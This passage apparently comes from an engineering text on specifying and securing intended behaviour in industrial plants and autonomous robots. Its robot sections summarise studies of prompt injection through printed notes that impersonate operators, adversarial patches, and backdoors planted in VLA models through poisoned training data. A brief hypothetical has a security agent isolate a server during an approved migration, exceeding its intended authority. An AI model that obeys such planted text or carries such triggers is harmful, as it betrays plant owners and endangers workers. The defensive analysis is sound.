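This division is useful, but a plant also has an owner, whose wishes may differ from the user's. If Vitek Boden had caused the Maroochy sewage spill while he still supervised the site, the system would have done what its user expected. We would recognise the failure only by comparing the result with what the owner, the council, wanted.

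Even honest people can disagree about what a system should do. Suppose a fire breaks out in the town while the pump's motor is running hot. The designer intended the motor to stop at a certain temperature, but the operator wants to keep it running because the fire crews need water. The owner might accept losing the pump to save a street, or might fear losing the town's only pump. Neither security staff nor the pump's manufacturer can settle this, so the owner has to decide beforehand which limits an operator may override in an emergency and which nobody may override.

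Intended behaviour has to mean the behaviour that the responsible people have specified and authorised for stated conditions, not just what somebody had in mind. The specification can still be wrong, but other people can examine it and test the system against it. Engineers have methods for deriving the specified limits from the losses the owner wants to avoid.

### Where the idea came from

One of those methods is STPA-Sec (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security), which *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) presented as an extension of a safety technique. The underlying theory treats an accident as a failure to keep a system's behaviour within limits. Parts that each work perfectly can still cause an accident together, as the pump and valve do.

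STPA-Sec brings together experts in security, operations and the process itself to identify states in which the system is vulnerable to a loss and find ways to keep the system out of those states. For the waterworks, they would start with the loss of the water supply, identify "pump running without flow" as a dangerous state, and then list its possible causes, including a jammed valve, a forgetful operator and a forged flow reading. Young and Leveson deliberately moved the focus from threats to the structure that lets a threat cause a loss. They presented STPA-Sec as an addition to existing security methods and said only that it "may be suitable" for complex systems.

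Cyber-Informed Engineering, developed at Idaho National Laboratory, is mainly for the people who design and run physical equipment. Anderson, Benjamin and colleagues (2017) wrote an early statement of the idea, *Cyber-Informed Engineering*, for the US Department of Energy's nuclear office. They argued that protecting critical digital equipment takes more than a dedicated team of cybersecurity professionals. The laboratory's later *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* sets out 12 principles for use from a system's first concept to its retirement. Engineers consider what a sophisticated attacker could do to the process, then change the design to limit the damage or make it impossible. At the waterworks, they might add a small, permanently open pipe that carries water from the pump back to the well. Water would then keep moving through the pump even with the main valve shut, whatever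 the PLC commanded. The guide is meant to complement cybersecurity standards, so the owner would still change the PLC's default password.

The laboratory's consequence-driven method, usually called CCE, applies this thinking to an organisation's most critical functions. Idaho National Laboratory starts from the assumption that a skilled and determined attacker "can and will" penetrate the targeted network. Industrial Cyber's *CIE and CCE methodologies can deliver engineered industrial systems* lists its four phases:

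1. Consequence prioritisation: choosing the events that would do the most serious harm.
2. System-of-systems analysis: mapping the equipment, people and suppliers that the threatened function depends on.
3. Consequence-based targeting: working out how an attacker could bring the event about.
4. Mitigations and protections: interrupting the attack or removing its effect.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021) promises engineering solutions, "not just cyber controls". Dale Peterson, a long-standing commentator on industrial security and the method's best-known critic, found much to like in Andy Bochman and Sarah Freeman's book on CCE, but was disappointed that CCE is "not primarily a consequence reduction methodology" (Peterson, 2021). If an expert attacker will get in regardless, one would expect most of the effort to go into making the intrusion harmless. The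 order of the phases gives his criticism some support. The team studies the attacker's route in detail before it chooses a remedy, so it may be tempted to block that route and leave the pump as fragile as before. The method doesn't require this, though, and the team could just as well fit the return pipe.

Ralph Langner, the German consultant known for his analysis of Stuxnet, goes furthest in shifting the focus away from attackers. The argument appears in an unsigned post on the blog of his company, which makes OTbase, software for managing OT equipment. *Mastering OT Security is not about defending against threats* describes a cyber attack as one case of a human-built system being made to malfunction, alongside accidental misconfiguration and systems that cannot cope with changes their owners want to make. The post recommends building "robust" systems that behave reasonably well in all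 these situations, and accuses sellers of threat intelligence of keeping customers in an endless chase.

OTbase has a product to sell, and the post gives no figures for its claim that non-malicious problems are far more frequent. Its main point does not depend on that claim, since an operator's mistake and an attacker's command can ruin the same pump. But robustness against common mistakes may not be enough against an attacker. An attacker with the plant's drawings can immediately choose a combination of settings that staff would almost never enter by accident.

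These approaches differ most in when they consider the attacker. An STPA-Sec team identifies the dangerous states first, then adds attackers to the list of possible causes. A CCE team assumes from the start that the attacker is inside, and later plans the attack in detail. Cyber-Informed Engineering makes the attacker's capabilities part of ordinary design work, while Langner's approach hardly distinguishes attackers from other sources of trouble. CCE's detailed planning is most useful when a plant has a few catastrophic outcomes and a capable enemy. A small utility is more likely to suffer from mistakes and simple intrusions, and could get much of the benefit from a return pipe and a flow switch.

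### Is this only functional safety renamed?

A safety engineer could fairly object that none of this is new. Functional safety already involves setting limits, fitting independent shut-offs and testing them, so the flow switch would be documented in the same way in a safety file and a security file. Menon and Vidalis, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, explain that engineers can treat hazards with cyber causes like any other safety hazard, by reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

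The goals overlap, but they cover different losses. The IEC 61508 definition that Belliardi quotes limits safety to freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to people's health, including harm that follows from damage to property or the environment. A ruined pump or a week of spoiled products can fall outside that definition if nobody is hurt, though either can be unacceptable to the owner.

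Responding correctly also gives no protection when the input is false, as with the board under the level sensor. Safety engineers often fit a second sensor in case the first fails. If each sensor fails to respond on one occasion in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail together on one in 10,000. But if both have the same factory password, an attacker who can disable one can disable the other, so the calculation no longer holds.

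Paul (2015) writes in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)* that safety engineering has traditionally left out malevolent behaviour, although researchers and standards committees had begun to address the gap by then. The Triton intruders attacked the safety system itself, which a calculation based on random failures would not have predicted. The IEC draft states that an automation and control system cannot be deemed safe unless it is also secure. Even so, if the only serious loss at a plant is injury and the last protection is purely mechanical, such as a spring-loaded relief valve, the owner may need little beyond good safety engineering and a lock on the valve. The valve opens at the same pressure whether the cause is a fault or an attacker.

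### Can anyone audit a goal this wide?

An auditor can confirm in a few minutes that nobody can log in to a PLC with its factory password, but the claim that the pump will survive every attack in *A* concerns events that have mostly never happened. Ross and colleagues accept that people can observe that a system is insecure but cannot prove by observation that an arbitrary system is secure. They also call judgements of adequate security subjective and dependent on context.

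Their answer is an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to evidence and states its assumptions. At the waterworks, the claim could be that the pump never runs for more than 60 seconds without flow, even if an attacker controls the PLC. The evidence might include a wiring diagram showing that the flow switch cuts the motor's power directly, an inspection confirming that the switch has no network connection, and a yearly test in which staff start the pump against a closed valve and time the shutdown. An auditor can check each item and fail the plant if the shutdown takes 90 seconds or nobody has run the test for three years.

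The auditor cannot confirm that the owner has thought of every attack, so the verdict is conditional on *A*, and somebody with engineering knowledge has to judge whether *A* is reasonable. This takes more work than a checklist, and a weak argument can pass if it is worded convincingly. Checklists are easier to audit because they establish less. A changed password, for example, does not prove that nobody can get in. Ross and colleagues say that evidence of compliance with a set of criteria cannot by itself support a claim of adequate security. In *System Security*, an article in a reference work for systems engineers, Winstead, Chan and Willett warn that security functions without such assurance are a "veneer" that inspires unearned trust.

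*Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States* (Culler, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) includes a scoring rubric for state grants. Even a simple score is useful, because it may show that a design team has considered the consequences of an attack. It does not prove how the system will behave, so someone still has to test the equipment, such as a pump.

The objection is strongest for autonomous software. Belliardi, speaking for himself rather than the IEC, warns that auditing AI agents may not be possible. Their outputs can change even when the inputs do not, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. An auditor might never find out why such an agent closed the valve, but could still start the pump against the closed valve and time how long the flow switch takes to cut the power.

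## What changes when the system decides for itself?

An autonomous system chooses its own actions, within some range, without a person approving each one. Suppose the waterworks buys a wheeled robot with an arm to carry treatment chemicals from the store to the dosing room. An operator tells it to put a container of hypochlorite, a disinfectant, on the rack by the dosing pump. The operator doesn't specify which container, route or grip to use, so the robot chooses them. A wrong choice could be dangerous, because the waterworks keeps acid on another rack, and hypochlorite mixed with acid gives off chlorine gas.

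### From camera image to movement

A robot that can follow such an instruction relies on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the network's output matches a set of examples.

In one common design, a vision-language model, trained on images and text, plans the task. It turns a camera image and an instruction into a list of steps, which conventional software turns into movement. In another design, a vision-language-action (VLA) model turns the same inputs directly into movement. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as *a*(*t*) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *l*), where *x*(*t*) is the camera image at time *t*, *l* is the instruction and *a*(*t*) is the robot's next action. Each action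 changes the next camera image, so a small early error can grow as the robot moves.

| Step | At the waterworks | What can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The operator asks for hypochlorite on the rack by the pump | Speech, typed text, the fleet software that hands out jobs |
| Perception | The cameras show containers, racks, labels and people | Lighting, faulty or deceived sensors, text and patterns in the scene |
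| Situation | The robot estimates where it is and which racks are free | Stored maps, records of earlier jobs, messages from other robots |
| Planning | The model picks a container, a rack and a route | Everything above, plus training data, model updates and any cloud service that runs the model |
| Action | Software turns the plan into motor commands | Control software, network messages, speed and force settings |

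In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) divide this chain more finely, into twelve places where an attacker can first gain influence. Of the 58 attacks they catalogued up to mid-August 2026, 29 involved cameras and other sensors, and only two involved the robot's memory or other background information. They caution that these counts reflect what researchers have studied, not how dangerous each kind of attack is. Memory may deserve more study than it gets, because a false record, such as "the acid rack is now the hypochlorite rack", could affect every later job.

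### Ordinary input can act as a command

A PLC receives its set point and its sensor readings as separate values, so a false reading can't change the set point. In a language-driven robot, the operator's instructions and any text the robot sees on a wall go into the same model. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a study of robots that work in teams, distinguishes tampering with the task instruction from placing text in the robot's surroundings. In the second case, the instruction arrives unaltered, so checking who sent it doesn't reveal the attack.

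Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, measured how often this works. They used three vision-language models as planners for an arm that sorts plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. Each model received an instruction and a photograph of a real workspace with a printed note on the table, and named an item and a basket. The arm never moved. In 5,400 of the 5,670 trials, the note was written to redirect the job. These attacks succeeded in 27.0 percent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent with Qwen3-VL-32B. In the other 270 trials, the note was a harmless greeting, and no model made the mistakes the attacks were meant to cause.

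The wording of the note made a large difference. Plain labels, such as one marking a basket as the default, never worked. Notes that claimed to come from an operator, the control system or a safety authority worked in 57 to 80 percent of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the instruction. A more detailed instruction gave no protection. Overall, notes worked most often on both models when the operator spelled out the sorting rule, because a note could then propose a different one.

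The model's written explanation mentioned the note in 99.9 percent of the successful attacks. The models had read the text correctly but treated it as an order. Liu and colleagues argue that a robot needs to establish both what a text means and what it is permitted to change.

*CHAI* (2025) reports a similar result for a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its way. The researchers scored the model's decisions on photographs from the vehicle's camera. With no sign in view, GPT-4o wrongly chose to drive on in about 4 percent of cases. With a printed sign telling it to proceed, it made the same mistake in 88 percent of cases when the sign was on the obstacle and 93 percent when the sign stood to one side. In one case, GPT-4o's response mentioned a possible collision but still recommended moving forward. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not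 hold for newer ones. Ignoring all text isn't a general solution, because the waterworks robot has to read the labels on the containers and a self-driving car has to obey a road worker's sign.

An image containing no words can also mislead a robot. Wang and colleagues tested this on a physical ROKAE robot arm controlled by OpenVLA-7B, a freely available VLA model. The arm had to put a bottle into a pot and move a toy tiger from one bowl to another. They ran each task 50 times in an ordinary scene and 50 times with a specially designed printed pattern in view. With the pattern, successes fell from 36 to 6 for the bottle and from 29 to 4 for the tiger.

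This attacker could not alter the robot's software or send it commands, but had inside information about the model and a recording of the start of the arm's movement. The attack would be harder without them. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a smaller but still large effect on another physical robot, an Aloha. Across two tasks and two models, success rates fell from 55–76 percent to 23–36 percent.

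### Nobody can read the approved behaviour from the model

An engineer can open a PLC's program and find the instruction that opens the inlet valve. OpenVLA-7B has about 7 billion weights, and no group of them forms a readable rule such as "keep hypochlorite away from acid". The owner can still compare the weights with a known good copy, but can't tell from reading them what the robot will do in a given scene.

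The owner therefore has to specify results, such as "no hypochlorite on the acid rack", and test whether the robot achieves them. A test covers only the scenes that somebody thought to include. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that in simulations, OpenVLA failed 23.5 percent of tasks in ordinary scenes and 39.5 percent when the researchers added a harmless patch, unrelated to the task, to the image. If the waterworks tests its robot in a room with bare walls and then puts up a safety poster, the test results may no longer apply.

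Wang and colleagues' robot arm often failed even when nobody interfered, which also complicates the idea of approved behaviour. A single success rate doesn't distinguish minor failures from serious ones. An owner can accept some failures in which the robot drops an empty container or stops and asks for help, but needs a much stricter limit on failures that put chemicals in the wrong place.

### An update can change behaviour without a coding fault

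Suppose the supplier retrains the waterworks robot to handle a new, shorter, wider container. The new training examples come from a site where the correct rack is always the nearest one, so the model learns to favour the nearest rack. At the waterworks, that rack may hold acid. Nobody has made a programming error or broken into anything, and the update carries a valid signature.

The bracket-inspection model described earlier missed most cracks, so a test on known cracked brackets would have exposed the problem. An attacker can make a change that is much harder to notice by adding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoor into π0-fast, a VLA model, and ran the model on a Franka robot arm. They altered 4 percent of the training demonstrations so that, when a certain object and a certain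 word were both present, the arm would perform a different task from the one the operator requested. In hardware evaluations of 200 trials, the arm carried out the attacker's whole sequence in an average of 50 percent of the triggered trials. Without the trigger, it completed 60 percent of its normal tasks.

An acceptance test with 1,000 or even 100,000 ordinary containers would not reveal such a backdoor unless the trigger appeared. Liu and colleagues conclude that good performance on normal tasks doesn't show that a model is trustworthy. They recommend tracing where the training data came from, checking that nobody has altered the weights, comparing model versions and searching for triggers. The waterworks could ask its supplier to run the old and new models on the same few thousand scenes and have a person review every scene where their choices differ. This would catch the preference for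 the nearest rack if the scenes include racks at different distances, but could still miss a well-hidden trigger.

If the robot's planner runs on a cloud service, the provider could replace the model without sending any file to the plant. The owner would then need advance notice of each change, or the right to stay on a tested version until staff have checked the new one.

### The system can exceed its authority with no intruder present

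The waterworks robot cleans floors at night, so its electronic badge opens every door. One afternoon, an operator asks the robot for hypochlorite, but a trolley blocks its usual route to the dosing room. The robot finds a shorter way through a room where a technician has opened a chlorine line for maintenance, and drives in. The door logs a valid badge. The robot has permission to enter the room, but the operator did not authorise it to go there during maintenance.

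This gap arises because the robot has permissions for all its jobs, while each job needs only some of those permissions. Separate permissions for each job would have kept the door shut, but they would not stop the robot from leaving a container in front of an emergency exit in a room it has to enter.

Liu and colleagues reserve the word "security" for protection against deliberate attackers, so they would class this event as a safety failure. Under NIST's broader definition, which includes authorised use among the causes of loss, it could also be a security failure. The robot experiments described above don't test for this problem, because a researcher played the attacker in each one. Their ordinary trials show only that robots can fail without interference, for example by dropping a bottle, which doesn't involve exceeding their authority. The argument about robots in plants therefore rests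 on how permissions work rather than on a recorded incident.

### Robots still have ordinary software flaws

Conventional security remains just as necessary. On 11 May 2026, Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms that work alongside people, disclosed a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs them. Hannover Messe's *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026) explains that anyone who could reach a certain network port could run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in. The company rated the flaw, CVE-2026-8153, 9.8 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 5.25.1. CISA's *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026) lists the product as deployed worldwide in critical manufacturing.

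The danger was less immediate than the rating suggests. TechRadar reports that an attack required the affected service to be switched on and reachable, and that CISA knew of no public exploitation when it published its advisory. A firewall rule would have blocked outsiders from reaching the port, but not an intruder already on the plant network.

A flaw can also affect several types of robot at once. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree shared firmware with a flaw that let an attacker run commands with full privileges. Fleet software creates a similar risk on a larger scale. Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET says in Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* that the machine "is rarely the point of entry". He considers stolen credentials,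 fleet consoles, cloud services and update channels easier targets, and points out that one of them may give an attacker influence over many robots. ESET sells protection for such systems, but the Polish attack is consistent with his point, since those attackers also spread through a shared network.

### Belliardi's list, point by point

In his May 2026 slides, Belliardi, secretary of IEC committee TC 65, also lists fourteen difficulties that machine learning and autonomous agents create for classical security, again as his own opinion. He describes classical security as built around roles, tolerable risk, requirements, incidents that investigators can reproduce, and compensating measures, which are often patches.

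*Agents can change roles.* An agent might plan a job, operate the equipment and diagnose a fault within a minute, so no single role in an access policy fits it. People change roles too, and an owner can make the agent request new credentials whenever it starts a different kind of work. A change that involves no login is harder to control. For example, when a planner followed a note that claimed to be an operator's override, it gave the note an operator's authority without any login.

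*Risk is hard to quantify.* Belliardi attributes this to the systems' probabilistic behaviour, but engineers can measure random failures by repeating a test. If a system succeeds in 36 of 50 trials, for example, they can be 95 percent confident that its true success rate is between about 58 and 83 percent. Rare failures take far more trials to measure. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one container in 10,000 ends up on the wrong rack, the waterworks would need about 30,000 trials without an error. At 60 containers a day, that would take 500 days, and an update could make the results obsolete.

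Attackers are a bigger obstacle than randomness. Wang and colleagues' arm performed far worse when the printed pattern was in view, and an owner can't calculate how often someone will place such a pattern there. Classical OT security has the same problem, which is one reason IEC 62443 grades attackers by their means rather than by how often they attack.

*Incidents may not be reproducible.* The evidence is mixed. Samarakoon and colleagues set their models to the least random output available and still saw some variation, so they ran each condition ten times. *CHAI* says that exactly the same results cannot be guaranteed. Yet in a hardware test in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a Franka arm moved to the attacker's chosen position and stopped when the researchers put a printed patch in view. It resumed its task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. A pattern over many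 runs often recurs even if a single run does not. Investigators can look for that pattern if the robot has saved its camera images, instruction and model version. Conventional equipment can also lose evidence, as the PLCs at the Polish heat and power plant did when staff reset them.

*Faults need retraining instead of a patch.* Belliardi says that owners cannot patch single components and may have to retrain the model on new data. This is too broad for a whole robot, since an ordinary update fixed the PolyScope flaw. Even some weaknesses in a model respond to changes around it. Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences that left the weights alone:

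- An added instruction to ignore text in the scene cut successful attacks by 75 to 100 percent, depending on the model.
- A second check of the plan against the original instruction cut them by 85 to 100 percent.
- Software that covered up all text in the image stopped every attack, but would also hide the labels on the waterworks' containers.

Backdoors provide better support for Belliardi's argument. In simulation, Li and colleagues' backdoor worked in about 75 percent of triggered trials on OpenVLA. Adding random noise to the image or slightly changing the instruction made no real difference. Screening instructions with a separate language model reduced the rate to 55 percent. Putting a protective phrase in front of each instruction reduced it to zero, but the robot then also failed all its normal tasks. Retraining may not remove a backdoor either, because Liu and colleagues cite work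 on backdoors that persist through further training. The owner might have to restore a version of the model from before the tampering, which requires knowing when it happened.

Belliardi says auditing may not be possible, though this depends partly on the system's design. If a planner gives reasons, auditors can examine them, and in Samarakoon and colleagues' trials the explanations nearly always mentioned the note that had caused the error. However, a written explanation does not prove how the model reached its decision, and many VLA models produce none. Belliardi also says availability is difficult to assess, and Li and colleagues' simulations show why. One attack using altered images left the robot arm motionless in an average of 60 to 95 percent of trials, depending on the model, although no equipment had failed.

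He warns that developers build models with components from many sources that nobody has fully vetted, and the poisoned demonstrations show the harm one bad source can do. He says developers should change a model's behaviour through carefully selected data and tests, and show it examples of bad input. Both are sensible, but neither protects against a trigger the developers haven't imagined. He calls testing "still in its infancy", which fits the evidence up to late 2025, when Li and colleagues found that researchers had tried most attacks on VLA models only in simulation and on a single model.

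Belliardi also says that nobody has fully tested the protocols through which agents communicate, and Liu and colleagues find little research on trust between robots. He complains that the terminology is unsettled, and the World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* agrees that the field lacks a standard name. He warns that attackers will use AI themselves, and *CHAI* has already done this in the laboratory, using one language model to help mislead another. Finally, he calls for guardrails, and the most promising kind is a separate monitor that can override the robot.

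Taken together, his list is strongest on backdoors and supply chains, and weakest where it suggests that probabilistic systems cannot be measured or repaired. An owner who adopts a robot keeps all the old security goals and adds a new one to each:

| Old goal | New goal | What must now be protected |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised people and programs send commands | Text, speech and images from the surroundings cannot change the task without authorisation | The separation of instructions from observations; sensors, memory and the scene itself |
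| The controller runs the approved program | The model produces acceptable results under stated conditions, including scenes an attacker has altered | The weights, the test scenes and the records that link each result to a model version |
| Updates come unaltered from the supplier | Each update preserves the behaviour the owner accepted | Training data and labels, the training process, and an earlier version to return to |
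| Users stay within their permissions | The robot stays within the authority of its current job | Permissions for each job, and limits that the model cannot change |
| Outsiders cannot reach the equipment | One compromised service cannot misdirect the whole fleet | Fleet consoles, cloud accounts, update channels and messages between robots |

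## How can intended behaviour be written down so that it can be checked?

A limit that a robot's model cannot change is useful only if it is written precisely enough to check. An inspector can measure whether a robot brakes within 0.3 seconds when a person comes closer than 3.88 metres, but not whether it "takes care near people". Engineers can derive such precise rules step by step from the harm they want to prevent.

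### From losses to constraints

STPA, the safety method behind STPA-Sec, provides one such derivation. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins with losses, meaning anything the people involved would find unacceptable. For example, the owner of a driverless vehicle that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk might list an injured person, damaged goods and orders that never ship.

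The next step is to name the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. For the vehicle, one hazard is "moving while closer to a person than the minimum separation". The analysis assumes that the person won't step aside, although most people would. Leveson and Thomas suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out causes such as "brake failure", which come later. They also advise against the word "unsafe", because it doesn't specify which states are unsafe.

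Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the vehicle must keep the minimum separation while it moves. If somebody does come too close, a further constraint requires the vehicle to detect this and prevent contact.

The team then examines each command that a controller can give and looks for contexts in which it would cause a hazard. A command can go wrong in four ways, shown here for the vehicle's "brake" command:

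| How the command goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Constraint on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | It does not brake when a person is within the minimum separation | It must brake in that situation |
| Given when it causes harm | It brakes so hard that a tall load falls off | It must not brake harder than the load allows |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It brakes too long after the person comes within the separation | It must brake within a set time |
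| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It releases the brakes while the vehicle is still moving towards the person | It must hold the brakes until the vehicle stops or the way is clear |

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) uses a fixed form for these constraints, in which a controller "shall" provide a command in one context and "shall not" provide it in another. Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, but a team may still miss a context, such as a tall load on a sloping floor.

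The context has to describe the real situation, not the controller's estimate of it. This matters for security because a vehicle with a blinded scanner could run somebody over without violating the constraint "brake when the scanner reports a person". If the constraint is instead "brake when a person is within the minimum separation", the same event is a violation, and the blinded scanner is one of its possible causes.

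### From a constraint to a number

The method produces the form of a rule, but the numbers have to come from physics and measurement. In Leveson and Thomas's main example, an aircraft's automatic brakes must engage within "TBD seconds" (to be determined) of touchdown.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle travels at 2.0 m/s and brakes at 2.0 m/s². It takes 0.3 seconds to react, and the owner wants 0.2 metres to spare. Braking then lasts 2.0 ÷ 2.0 = 1.0 second and covers 2.0² ÷ (2 × 2.0) = 1.0 metre. Meanwhile a person walks straight towards the vehicle at 1.6 m/s. The required separation is:

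*S* = 1.6 × (0.3 + 1.0) + 2.0 × 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 3.88 m

Collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, already use a rule of this kind, called speed and separation monitoring. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give the formula from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 as *S*p = *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r. Its terms correspond to the vehicle's as follows:

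| Part of the vehicle's calculation | Distance | Term in the robot formula |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the vehicle reacts and brakes | 2.08 m | *S*h |
| The vehicle travels at full speed before the brakes act | 0.60 m | *S*r |
| The vehicle travels while braking | 1.00 m | *S*s |
| Margin | 0.20 m | *C*, how far a person can intrude before detection, plus *Z*d and *Z*r, the errors in locating the person and the robot |

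The vehicle's owner uses one margin to cover quantities that the robot formula treats separately. A real design would have to justify each quantity, and 0.2 metres might not be enough.

Bricher and Müller leave out the stopping distance because their experimental robot, instead of stopping, slows until any contact would stay within limits on force and pressure. They also count the person's movement only during the reaction time. The same calculation for the warehouse vehicle would give 0.48 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 1.28 metres. That is too short even if the person stands still, since the vehicle needs 1.6 metres to stop.

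ISO 13855, a general standard for machinery, supports the longer calculation. *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025), a Motion and Mechatronics article drawn from material by the safety-equipment maker Pilz, gives the formulas in the 2024 edition. They multiply the person's speed by the whole time until the machine stops, then add the distance the hazard itself moves. For the vehicle, the two parts are 2.08 and 1.60 metres, the same as in the table. Engineers who measure the stopping time have to use the highest of ten measurements, since an average would be too short in about half of all stops.

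According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 edition of the robot standard, ISO 10218-1, excludes applications involving mobile platforms. Copying the robot formula therefore does not bring the vehicle under that standard.

A cautious number can also cause a different loss, such as orders that don't ship. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a robot arm moving parts near people for 15,000 seconds. With the classical rule, which assumes that the person keeps approaching at constant speed, the robot completed its task 41 times. With a controller that used the person's measured acceleration and could move the arm out of the way, it completed the task 994 times. Both changes contributed, so the difference doesn't show how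 much the assumption alone reduced the robot's output. The new controller also relies more on its sensors. If they wrongly show that a person is slowing down, it could let the arm move too fast.

### Envelopes, invariants, design domains and temporal logic

The separation rule is part of the vehicle's operating envelope, the limits on speed, position and other quantities within which it should stay. These limits can depend on one another. Parma and colleagues quote a formula that turns the classical separation rule into a maximum speed for each distance *d*. With *h* for the person's speed, *a* for braking, *r* for reaction time and *m* for the margin, it becomes:

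*v*max = √(*h*² + (*ar*)² + 2*a*(*d* − *m*)) − *ar* − *h*

The formula gives 2.0 m/s at 3.88 metres, as it should, about 1.56 m/s at 3 metres, and zero at 0.68 metres. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a simpler envelope, in which a robot stops inside an inner boundary, runs at full speed beyond an outer one, and changes speed linearly with distance between them. If the owner set the vehicle's boundaries at 0.68 and 3.88 metres, its speed would never exceed the formula's limit. Halfway between them, it could travel at 1.0 m/s, while the formula would allow 1.15 m/s. The owner might accept that small loss of speed for a rule that is easier to inspect.

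An envelope cannot reveal a false reading that looks normal. When a board lodged under the town's level sensor, the reading of 4.2 metres was well within limits. An invariant, a relation between measurements that holds whenever the system works properly, can expose this kind of fault. For a tank with a floor area of 100 square metres:

100 × (rise in level per hour) = inflow − outflow

If the inlet is shut and the town is still drawing water, a constant level reading breaks the invariant. A leak also breaks it, so a violation shows that something is wrong but not what. An attacker who controls all three readings can avoid a violation by choosing false values that agree with one another.

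Both kinds of rule hold only under certain conditions. The operational design domain states the conditions of place, weather, traffic and task for which engineers designed an autonomous system. The warehouse vehicle's domain might be "indoors, on a dry floor, among people who walk". If a wet floor halves its deceleration to 1.0 m/s², braking takes 2 seconds and 2 metres, and the 3.88-metre rule no longer applies because the required separation rises to 6.48 metres.

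The declared domain can be incomplete. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, apply the idea to software agents that defend computer networks. Their domain lists the authorised and forbidden assets, times, types of data and responses. In one invented scenario, an agent detects files being renamed in bulk on an important server, treats this as possible ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming is part of an approved migration, but the owner had not included the migration period in the domain. The isolation disrupts a service that customers use. In their example of a well-specified domain, an agent without current information about planned changes can only recommend actions, which a person must approve.

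Temporal logic adds exact statements about order and time. It joins ordinary conditions with operators such as G ("always"), F ("at some point") and U ("until"), and a time range can limit each one. With *d* for the distance to the nearest person and *S*(*v*) for the required separation at speed *v*, the vehicle's rule is:

G( (*v* > 0 and *d* < *S*(*v*)) → F[0, 0.3 s] ( *braking* U (*v* = 0 or *d* ≥ *S*(*v*)) ) )

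In words, whenever the vehicle is moving and a person is too close, the vehicle must start braking within 0.3 seconds and keep braking until it has stopped or the person is far enough away. Here "braking" means slowing at 2.0 m/s² or more.

The vehicle cannot guarantee the simpler rule "always keep the required separation while moving", because somebody may step out from behind a rack 2 metres ahead. Since the vehicle cannot control the person, the rule has to describe the vehicle's response. Even then, a vehicle travelling at 2.0 m/s would obey the rule and still hit the person at about 1.4 m/s. Where racks hide people, the owner needs another rule that makes the vehicle drive as if somebody were standing just out of sight and about to walk out. If that spot is 2 metres away, the formula allows about 0.98 m/s.

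### What a monitor can enforce

Once a rule is exact, a program can watch the system and intervene before it breaks the rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what such a monitor can achieve if it sees only the steps a program takes and can halt the program before a forbidden one. Any rule that it can enforce must meet three conditions:

- The monitor can judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs that might have happened.
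- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite time.

Computer scientists call a rule that something must never happen a "safety property", whether or not the rule concerns injury. In Schneider's example, a program must not send a message after it has read a file. Access control rules are also safety properties, and Basin and colleagues (2012) include access rules that depend on what somebody did earlier.

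The rule "the vehicle eventually delivers the pallet" does not qualify, because a late vehicle might still deliver, so the monitor could never report a violation. A rule against leaking information does not qualify either, but for a different reason. Suppose the owner doesn't want outsiders to work out the staff's shifts from the vehicle's published routes. One day's routes may look harmless, and the leak appears only when somebody compares many possible days.

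Adding a deadline turns the promise into a safety property, "no pallet takes longer than 10 minutes". The monitor still cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the vehicle halts. Schneider makes the same point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can only report the late pallet. The braking rule also contains a deadline, so a monitor that could only halt the vehicle's software would not be enough. It needs its own control of the brakes, and the brakes must work within 0.3 seconds.

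Prohibitions alone are never a complete specification, because a vehicle that never leaves its charging point satisfies all of them. Operators have to rely on good design, testing and staff who notice missing pallets to ensure that it makes deliveries. But prohibitions combine easily. If one monitor enforces the speed limit and another enforces the separation, together they enforce both, and engineers can check each monitor separately.

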